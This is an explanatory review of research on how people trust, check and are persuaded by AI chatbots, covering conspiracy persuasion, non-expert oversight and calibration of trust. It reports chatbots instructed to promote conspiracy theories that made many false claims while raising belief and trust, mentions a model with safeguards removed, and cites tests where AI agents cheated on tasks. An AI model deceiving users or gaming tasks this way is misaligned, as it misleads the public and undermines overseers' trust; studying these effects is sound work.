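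If a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, its agreement could seem more independent than it is. A user who mentioned a suspicion in March may have forgotten that by June, when the chatbot brings up the same idea. In *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, Thaler and Wang (2026) of University College London have registered a trial to test whether memory has this kind of effect. About 1,000 participants will tell an AI interviewer where they think public approval of Donald Trump's trade and economic policies is heading, then predict whether it will rise over the next month. Some will get help from an AI that has access to the interview, some from an AI that doesn't, and some will get no help.

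Thaler and Wang expect the AI with memory to lean towards what each participant already thinks, and participants' predictions to follow the AI's. The registry lists the trial as in development and gives no results. The trial also concerns ordinary political forecasts, so we would learn little about secret knowledge even from a clear result.

### Can a chatbot talk people into a conspiracy theory?

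The strongest experimental evidence comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an LLM. The researchers randomly instructed the LLM to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

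| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

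Most of the models could raise belief in the theory about as well as they could lower it. But GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points. The first GPT-4o model moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Participants who heard that model argue for the theory rated it higher for telling them things they hadn't heard before than those who heard it argue against the theory (6.15 compared with 5.14 out of 10). Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. A model can therefore mislead people and gain their trust at the same time. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled all the conversations across the four experiments in which the model had followed its instructions, trust was slightly higher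 among those who had heard the case against the theory.

These results don't show that people thought the LLM had leaked a secret when it supported the theory. It gave them arguments and supposed evidence, and nobody told them that chatbots normally deny such theories. Participants also behaved unlike the suspicious user in the example, who hardly responds to denials. Their belief fell substantially when the LLM argued against the theory. After the first GPT-4o model had argued for the theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Someone who thought the model had leaked a secret might have seen the correction as a return to the cover-up.

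All participants were unsure at the start, so committed believers might respond differently. People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in both directions, while frequent AI users shifted theirs less. Political identification did not reliably affect the size of the shift, unlike in some of the experiments on partisan claims.

### The missing experiment

The case reports can't show how often people take an AI error for a hidden truth. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by late 2025, but that count depends on who comes forward and covers many kinds of delusion. Moore and colleagues excluded chats without signs of delusion, so their percentages describe severe cases, not chatbot users in general. They ask AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline conversations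 with independent researchers, which would give a better idea of how many people are affected.

The reports also cannot show that a prior belief in censorship causes people to read errors this way. People might already hold that belief, or they might adopt it afterwards to defend an answer they liked. Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that separates these possibilities.

Such an experiment could use an invented claim, for example that a fictional town hid the results of a water test. Researchers would randomly tell some participants that the chatbot's maker suppresses the claim, tell others that the chatbot makes random errors, and tell the rest nothing about the chatbot. They would also vary the background information to make the claim seem likely to some participants and unlikely to others. Everyone would then see the same ten denials and one slip, and rate the claim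 after each answer.

If people take an AI's slip for a hidden truth because they believe in censorship, the slip should raise belief in the claim most, and the AI's denials should lower it least, among people who had heard about the suppression. Researchers could also ask participants beforehand how often they would expect the AI to deny the claim if it were true and if it were false, then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each person's belief should change. Anyone whose belief rose much more than that after the slip would be doing more than following their priors. To test whether wanting the claim to be true explains the difference, researchers could promise some participants a bonus if it turned out to be true.

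## Can non-experts check an AI that knows more than they do?

People who doubt an AI's answer can try to check it, but many know less about the subject than the AI does. AI companies train chatbots partly on ratings from people who compare the chatbots' answers. Office workers review AI drafts on subjects they never studied, and managers decide whether to adopt systems whose work they couldn't do. If these people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, their approval is poor evidence that an answer is right. A model trained on such ratings may also learn to give answers that only look right.

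Research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is called "scalable oversight". An obvious baseline for judging a non-expert's checking is to accept every answer the AI gives.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave non-experts plenty of time to check. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts wrote or adapted the questions so that nobody could find the answer by pasting one into a search engine.

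For each question, participants first estimated how likely each choice was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots. A randomly chosen group received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide this research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

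One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two choices differed by one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, according to GPT-4's explanation. Someone who knew no Lojban could check this by looking up both words.

Participants who did their own research were right 74% of the time, and those with the AI-written guidance 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4, which would have saved each of them about 16 hours of research. They had good reason to try, since they earned $17.50 per question and later recruits could earn another $15 for each right answer, according to the paper's extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

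The guidance may have failed because much of it was poor. Experts looked at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers, and as a group they also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The study did not assign people to this group at random, and the group is too small to show whether GPT-4's answers held back people who were good at research.

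### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and suggest that people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

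Finding nothing wrong is a reason to trust an answer more, but how much more depends on how good the search was. Suppose a checker gives GPT-4's answer a probability of 0.75, and research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, the checker should move to 0.77 after finding no contradiction and to 0.60 after finding one. Averaged over the wrong answers, the checker's confidence is then

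$$0.8 \times 0.77 + 0.2 \times 0.60 \approx 0.74$$

This is slightly lower than before the research. With other numbers too, people who correctly judge how informative their research is will, on average, become less confident in wrong answers.

Now suppose the checker believes that research exposes 90% of wrong answers, but it exposes only 20%. The checker's confidence in an answer moves to 0.96 if they find no contradiction and to 0.25 if they find one. Their average confidence in wrong answers rises to 0.82.

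The participants' growing confidence in wrong answers therefore suggests that they misjudged their evidence, but not necessarily because they favoured evidence that agreed with GPT-4. They may have overestimated their ability to find mistakes, which is a prior about their competence. Only 12 questions had wrong answers, so misleading search results for a few of them could also have contributed.

Another participant, who found a legal question hard to follow, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That was reasonable for someone who would otherwise have been guessing.

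### When overriding the AI helps

On a two-choice question, a checker who rejects the AI's answer chooses the other one, which is right whenever the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the checker rejects a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy with checking} = a(1-f) + (1-a)h$$

Someone who accepts every answer has an accuracy of a. Checking does better if the wrong answers it corrects, (1 − a)h, outnumber the right answers it spoils, af. This gives

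$$\frac{f}{h} < \frac{1-a}{a}$$

Put more simply, more than half of the answers that the checker rejects must really be wrong. This gets harder as the AI improves.

| AI's accuracy | f/h must be below | Right answers a checker can reject, if they catch half of the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 in 3 | 33% |
| 75% | 1 in 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 1 in 9 | 6% |
| 98% | 1 in 49 | 1% |

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows that people can catch many of an AI's errors and still end up less accurate than the AI. They asked 192 people to discuss four questions each, on similar subjects, with GPT-3.5. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%.

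Participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so h was about 0.38. Their overall score implies that they were wrong on about 18% of the questions it had got right, so f was about 0.18. The ratio f/h was therefore nearly 1 in 2, when it needed to be below 1 in 3. Not all 72 successes came from good checking. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had drawn out contradictions or worked out the right answer from several replies.

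Half of the participants in that experiment first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both choices. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's own score, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much participants improved overall. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did seem to help on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

### Rare errors and costly ones

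An AI that is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers. A checker who catches ten of them gains nothing if they also reject ten of the 980 right answers. A warning sign justifies overriding this AI only if it is more than 49 times as likely to appear with a wrong answer as with a right one. A non-expert's feeling that something looks odd is rarely such strong evidence. But a non-expert who can't follow a legal argument may still be able to find out that a court case cited in it doesn't exist.

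Rare errors also make it hard to tell who checks well. A manager who reviews 100 of the AI's answers will find about two errors, which is too few to estimate what share of the AI's errors a checker catches.

The rule so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs C times as much as rejecting a right one, checking is worthwhile when

$$\frac{f}{h} < C \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

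Suppose a chatbot tells people that their symptoms can wait, and it is right 98% of the time. Anyone who rejects this advice sees a doctor, who finds any serious problem. If a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, checking the advice is better than always accepting it when f/h, the share of right answers rejected divided by the share of wrong answers rejected, is below 20/49, or about 0.41. A checker who catches half of the wrong answers can therefore send up to 20% of the other patients to a doctor unnecessarily and still do better than accepting every answer. If a missed emergency is more than 49 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, even sending everyone to a doctor is better than accepting every answer.

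This works because seeing a doctor is a safe alternative. If a non-expert has to choose between two doses of a drug and either could be fatal if wrong, C is 1 and the limit goes back to 1 in 49. High stakes are a reason to find someone who can check the AI properly, but they alone are not a reason for a non-expert to overrule it.

### When people and AI work together

Some earlier research was more encouraging about non-experts. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model did better on exam questions and questions about long stories than either people or the model did alone. The researchers thought cross-examining the model had helped.

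Recchia and colleagues reviewed transcripts of 399 attempts at exam questions and found that people who got the answer right had taken an average of 4.5 turns in the conversation, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best when they did not talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, which is less often the case with newer models.

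People may have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the transcripts do not prove that cross-examination was useless. Conversation length also made no significant difference for questions about the stories. People had only five minutes for each of those questions, too little to read the whole story, so few would have known the answer already.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone was better.

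Two of the three tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues describe from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues gave opposite results. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help, which was better than either scored alone. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with help, which was worse than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Non-experts checking an AI that knows more than they do are more like the people judging hotel reviews.

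People may do better with practice than these experiments suggest. Berger, Burton and colleagues reviewed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better in those conditions, but the evidence was tentative, and none of the studies had varied this feedback experimentally. Many non-experts outside the laboratory also get little feedback.

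Non-experts can also fail to benefit when the AI is right. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public used GPT-4o or one of two other models to work through medical scenarios. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These participants did no better than people who used their usual sources. Part of their difficulty was in the conversation itself, so checking the final answer more carefully would not have solved it.

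### What changes with stronger AI

GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 in these experiments date from 2023, and today's models are far better. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so overriding it is less likely to help and more likely to introduce a mistake. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Participants who caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself would have had less success with a model that was wrong without contradicting itself. But a stronger model could also give people better evidence to check.

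*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with ordinary online participants on tasks that ranged from science questions to spotting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so the model was right and the participants wrong on about 28%. Always replacing the model's answers with the participants' would have lost about three right answers for every wrong one corrected.

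Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, an increase that was not statistically significant.

A newer study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found people and AI more evenly matched. It used 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI is lying or whether its plan is dangerous. The researchers chose tasks that would be difficult for a model. Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3% right, and groups of three people, deciding by vote, got 62.5%.

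People who worked unaided were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. People who saw three possible answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of them. They did 7.3 points better than the unaided group on the questions Sonnet got right, so their overall score was about the same, at 61.7%.

The override rule shows a pattern that those totals don't. Seeing Sonnet's answers made people agree with it more, but mostly on questions it got wrong. Because some of these questions had more than two choices, h here is the share of wrong answers that people replaced with right ones. The ratio f/h was about 0.65 for people working alone and 0.80 for people who saw Sonnet's answers, both above the limit of 0.53 at Sonnet's accuracy.

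This comparison needs some caution because Shi and colleagues cannot show that they assigned people to conditions at random. On two of the eight question sets, Sonnet could search the web when tested alone but not when it suggested answers to people, so some of its suggestions may have been worse than its solo score implies.

Some of the lost corrections could be serious. People working alone recognised 89.7% of one set of unsafe plans as unsafe, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's suggestions.

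Non-experts can still help if they check the answers in which the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and online participants judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual participants 75.1%. The researchers then replaced the AI's verdict with the participants' majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The majority was right on 71.3% of these and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

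On those 280 sentences, a checker can help if f/h is below about 2/3. On the remaining sentences, where the AI was right about 92% of the time, f/h must be below about 1/12. A person whose f/h falls between these limits could therefore improve the AI's work on the 280 sentences but make it worse on the rest.

This arrangement depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did slightly worse than using the better of the two.

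Whether non-experts can check an AI also depends on whether they make different mistakes from it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either kind alone because humans and AI made different mistakes. Checkers who have already seen the AI's answer are more likely to repeat its mistakes.

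### Is it enough to know about automation bias?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

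Knowing that an AI makes mistakes does not seem to protect people much from its errors. Recchia and colleagues told all their participants that the AI made mistakes, and training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from the errors planted in ChatGPT's output. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on how far they followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, telling people that AI is unreliable made them more sceptical of AI in general, but an AI's specific false claims influenced them just as much.

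Even a warning that changes behaviour may not improve decisions. Suppose a checker rejects 30% of an AI's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and a reminder about automation bias doubles both rates.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy with the checker | Accuracy after the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 87% |
| 98% | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reminder makes the checker more useful with the weaker AI and more harmful with the stronger one. The ratio f/h has not changed, because the checker has become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result in an experiment with 400 people. A disclaimer and two other measures reduced over-reliance in some cases but generally did not help people rely on the AI's advice only when they should.

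The requirement to understand a system's limits may be more useful than the one about automation bias. An overseer who knows that a hiring system misreads foreign qualifications can concentrate on those applications, and will reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

People also have to use the checks available to them. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up. These lawyers knew how to look up the cases, and the courts treated the errors as a professional failure to check.

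The law does not always expect non-experts to check an AI's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

Article 26 of the AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A radiologist could meet this requirement for software that reads scans, but it is less clear who would be competent to oversee a system that outperforms the radiologist. By the override rule, that person would have to be right more than half the time when they overruled the system, but would not have to be better than it at reading scans.

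## What brings people's trust into line with an AI's accuracy?

Anyone who uses or oversees an AI needs some idea of how often it is right on the task at hand. Trust is calibrated when that idea matches the facts, so the thing to measure is a gap:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{how often people think the AI is right} - \text{how often it is right}$$

If users think a chatbot is right about tax law 90% of the time, but it is right 70% of the time, the gap between their estimate and its accuracy is +20 points, and they trust it too much. A negative gap means they trust it too little.

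Researchers have to measure the gap between people's trust and an AI's accuracy separately for each kind of task, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants, for example, predicted ChatGPT's overall score in mathematics almost perfectly, but they overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

### Why less trust is not better trust

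Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right. Whenever the user rejects an answer, they use their own, which is right half the time.

| What the user accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all answers | 72 | 18 | 77 |
| 60% of all answers, after a blanket warning | 48 | 12 | 68 |
| 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 76 | 8 | 84 |

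The blanket warning leads the user to reject six wrong answers and 24 right ones. They replace only half of those 30 with correct answers, so they end up with nine fewer correct answers than they would have had without the warning.

If an AI is right 80% of the time, a user needs discernment as well as calibration to score above 80. A user who knows the AI's accuracy but can't tell which answers are wrong does best by accepting all of them, which gives a score of 80. Accepting a random 80% of the answers, to match the AI's accuracy, would give a score of only 74.

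### Warnings

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments on an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by judging whether they had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of the first 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mix of cells.

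In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20%, and the third 29%. The groups did about equally well on the other samples, so the information seems to have helped students tell the AI's correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

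Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Their evidence is weak, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only on the last five of the ten samples.

A general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" also cut errors on these samples in the second experiment, from about 30% to 17%. In the third, with 243 people, it made no significant difference (32% with the warning and 35% without). People who did the task without an AI made errors on only 4% of the same samples.

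The group that estimated the AI's error rate most accurately also made the most errors. The AI was wrong 17% of the time. The uninformed group estimated 22%, the "20% wrong" group 27% and the "80% correct" group 35%. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did little to help the uninformed group, because the AI was wrong every time on one kind of sample and right every time on the rest.

The warnings could improve discernment because participants only had to look at the picture to check the AI. People who can't check an AI's answers can respond to a warning only by accepting fewer of them, both correct and incorrect, as in the second row of the table above.

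### Letting people adjust the answer

People who overrate their own judgment may need to accept more of an AI's advice. In 2018 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

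How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. In another study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and about 70% chose it when they could, whether the limit was 10, 5 or just 2 percentiles. But unlimited changes could undo the benefit of more people choosing the model. When people forecasting airline traffic could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount, 77% chose the model, but as a group they were no more accurate than people who couldn't change it.

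People also reacted less strongly to a model's errors when they could adjust its forecasts. In the fourth study, people made ten forecasts and then learned how far off they had been. Those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged lost confidence in the model, while those who had been able to adjust them did not. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust relied entirely on the model, compared with 12% of the others.

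All of this changes how readily people accept forecasts overall, but it doesn't help them see which ones are wrong. It was useful here because the model forecast better than they did. The same goes for describing an algorithm as the usual method. Greater tolerance of errors would be a drawback with a bad model, but Dietvorst and colleagues did not test one.

### Answering before the AI does

Another idea is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which interrupts automatic acceptance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this kind of forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did.

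Tests with LLMs are less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, not a significant difference. On the most practical parts, the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

Clinicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, while the AI alone scored 87%. When an AI is that much more accurate, sticking to a first answer that differs from the AI's is usually a mistake. Recchia and colleagues' participants and Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, but many still accepted wrong answers.

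Whether it is better to work alone before using an LLM may depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that working alone first helped people who had enough time, but people under time pressure wrote better essays if they had the LLM from the start.

Directing people's attention to something they can examine may help more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. An exercise focused on the plans' assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, although participants thought a "what if" exercise was more helpful.

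### Showing how uncertain the AI is

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words the model had been least certain to produce.

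None of the displays made people more accurate. The highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, both when it was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). The scores for each step were meant to encourage caution, but they made people less likely to click on links or search the web.

The problem may be the scores themselves. LLMs are often overconfident when they are wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good scores. If the AI from the earlier example, which gets 80 out of 100 answers right, shows high confidence on 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, it shows low confidence on only 12 answers, and 8 of those are right. A user who is right half the time without the AI should still accept all 12, so seeing the scores gives them no reason to decide differently.

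If the AI showed high confidence on 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, 12 of its 16 low-confidence answers would be wrong. A user who rejected those 16 would reach the score of 84 in the table without knowing anything about the subject.

### Explanations

An explanation might reveal a mistake, or just make the answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

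| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

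Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't quite support this, because people shown the full reasoning told them apart equally well and had the same overall accuracy (60%). The arguments for and against did lead people to accept fewer wrong answers, which matters if accepting an error is especially harmful. With only 25 people in each group, several of these differences could be due to chance.

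In other tests, explaining the AI's advice had no clear effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted strangers' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend, and LLM-written analyses of the AI's advice did not significantly change their accuracy or reliance. Yao's master's thesis on explainable AI (XAI), *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (2026), found that people ended up agreeing with wrong advice about news items around 61% of the time, whether or not the display highlighted the words the advice was based on.

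*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that an LLM's explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. People got 72.5% right with the explanations, 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 47% with its predicted probabilities. The explanations helped people use the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, though people corrected fewer than half of the wrong ones.

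The conflict may arise because some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text, but a physics problem may require knowledge the reader doesn't have.

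In the first study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people ended up agreeing with 9 of 13 wrong ChatGPT answers. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the paper's wider result, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Such inconsistencies are easy to check. AI-written research guidance also gave people something to check, but much of it misdirected them.

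### Telling people which answers were right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an assistant is by talking to it. In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice reasoning questions and discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

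On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of the students it had always helped, 80% of those it had helped half the time, and 61% of those it had always misled. The last figure is high partly because the student had felt unsure about the fifth question. But most of the misled students followed the assistant even though they had noticed its errors and rated it as often wrong (5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7).

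People did not learn to tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones without feedback on the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people followed helpful assistants 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time when they got feedback. Without feedback, they followed helpful assistants 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48% of the time.

Of these interventions, only feedback clearly helps people decide which AI to trust. It is less clear whether feedback helps them spot the occasional error of an AI that is usually right. People also rarely get feedback outside the laboratory.

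### People with strong prior beliefs

Most of these experiments avoided claims that participants already held strong beliefs about. Vicente and Matute invented the disease in their study partly for that reason, and the medical and engineering questions were too hard for most participants to have firm views on.

Jones and colleagues are an exception because they chose the first four questions from those each student felt surest about. The assistant was less persuasive when students were more confident. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth worked better than arguing for a falsehood only when people were already very confident. This is mildly good news because it suggests that confident people became more selective as well as more stubborn.

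The same explanation may suit some users and not others. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time when shown arguments for and against it, and 47% of the time when shown only the answer. Those who said they already knew the solution did better with only the answer (80%, compared with 62%). These subgroups are small, but an argument against a right answer could plausibly lead someone to doubt it when they would otherwise have recognised it as right.

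Belief in one's own competence is easier to work around, for example by allowing small adjustments and perhaps by having the AI stay silent on some questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. Selective advice made people who considered themselves expert more likely to accept the AI's advice, and tended to make others less likely to accept it.

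Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who consider themselves experts get tired of weighing advice against their own judgment, so they accept advice more readily when they get less of it. The AI withheld advice at random and its advice was always sound, so the higher acceptance didn't come from better advice, and participants had no bad advice to reject.

The best evidence on political beliefs comes from Amaddio and colleagues. They found that stating a higher accuracy for the fact-checker weakened the link between people's politics and their belief in a false claim, but did not remove it.

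### What opinion surveys measure

Surveys from 2026 show that Americans use AI more than they say they trust it. In the Quinnipiac poll, for example, far more people said they used AI for research than said they trusted its information most of the time.

Such a poll can't show whether trust is too low, because it doesn't specify a system or a task, so there is no error rate to compare the answers with. General attitudes also reflect much besides views on accuracy. A person can dislike AI companies and fear for their job but still know which questions a chatbot answers well. Republicans now think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, but that doesn't mean either party has a better idea of how often ChatGPT is right.

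To measure calibration, a survey would have to ask for an estimate that can be checked, such as how many of 100 questions about voting a named model would answer accurately and completely. In ISD's tests, GPT-5.5 did so for 89% of questions and Muse Spark for 61%. Someone who guessed 60 for both would be 29 points too low for GPT-5.5 and one point too low for Muse Spark.

Models can differ so much that no single level of trust in "AI" is right for all of them. In December 2026 tests of AI agents by the security company Gray Swan, the best model cheated in 0.8% of runs and the worst in 62.8%. Someone who expected every model to cheat about a third of the time would trust the best one far too little and the worst one far too much. Users would also need to know how often each model gets facts wrong, since that is a different failure from cheating on a task.

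### Beliefs that go out of date

Calibrated trust doesn't stay calibrated when companies keep replacing their models. Suppose a user once checked 100 answers from a chatbot and found 60 of them right. The company then releases a new model that is right 95% of the time. If the user pools the old and new answers, they will need 600 new ones before their estimate reaches 90%:

$$\frac{60 + 0.95 \times 600}{100 + 600} = 0.90$$

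If users count the old record as only ten answers' worth of evidence, 60 new answers are enough. They should therefore discount what they learned from earlier versions, but many don't know when the model has changed. An update can also make a system worse, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

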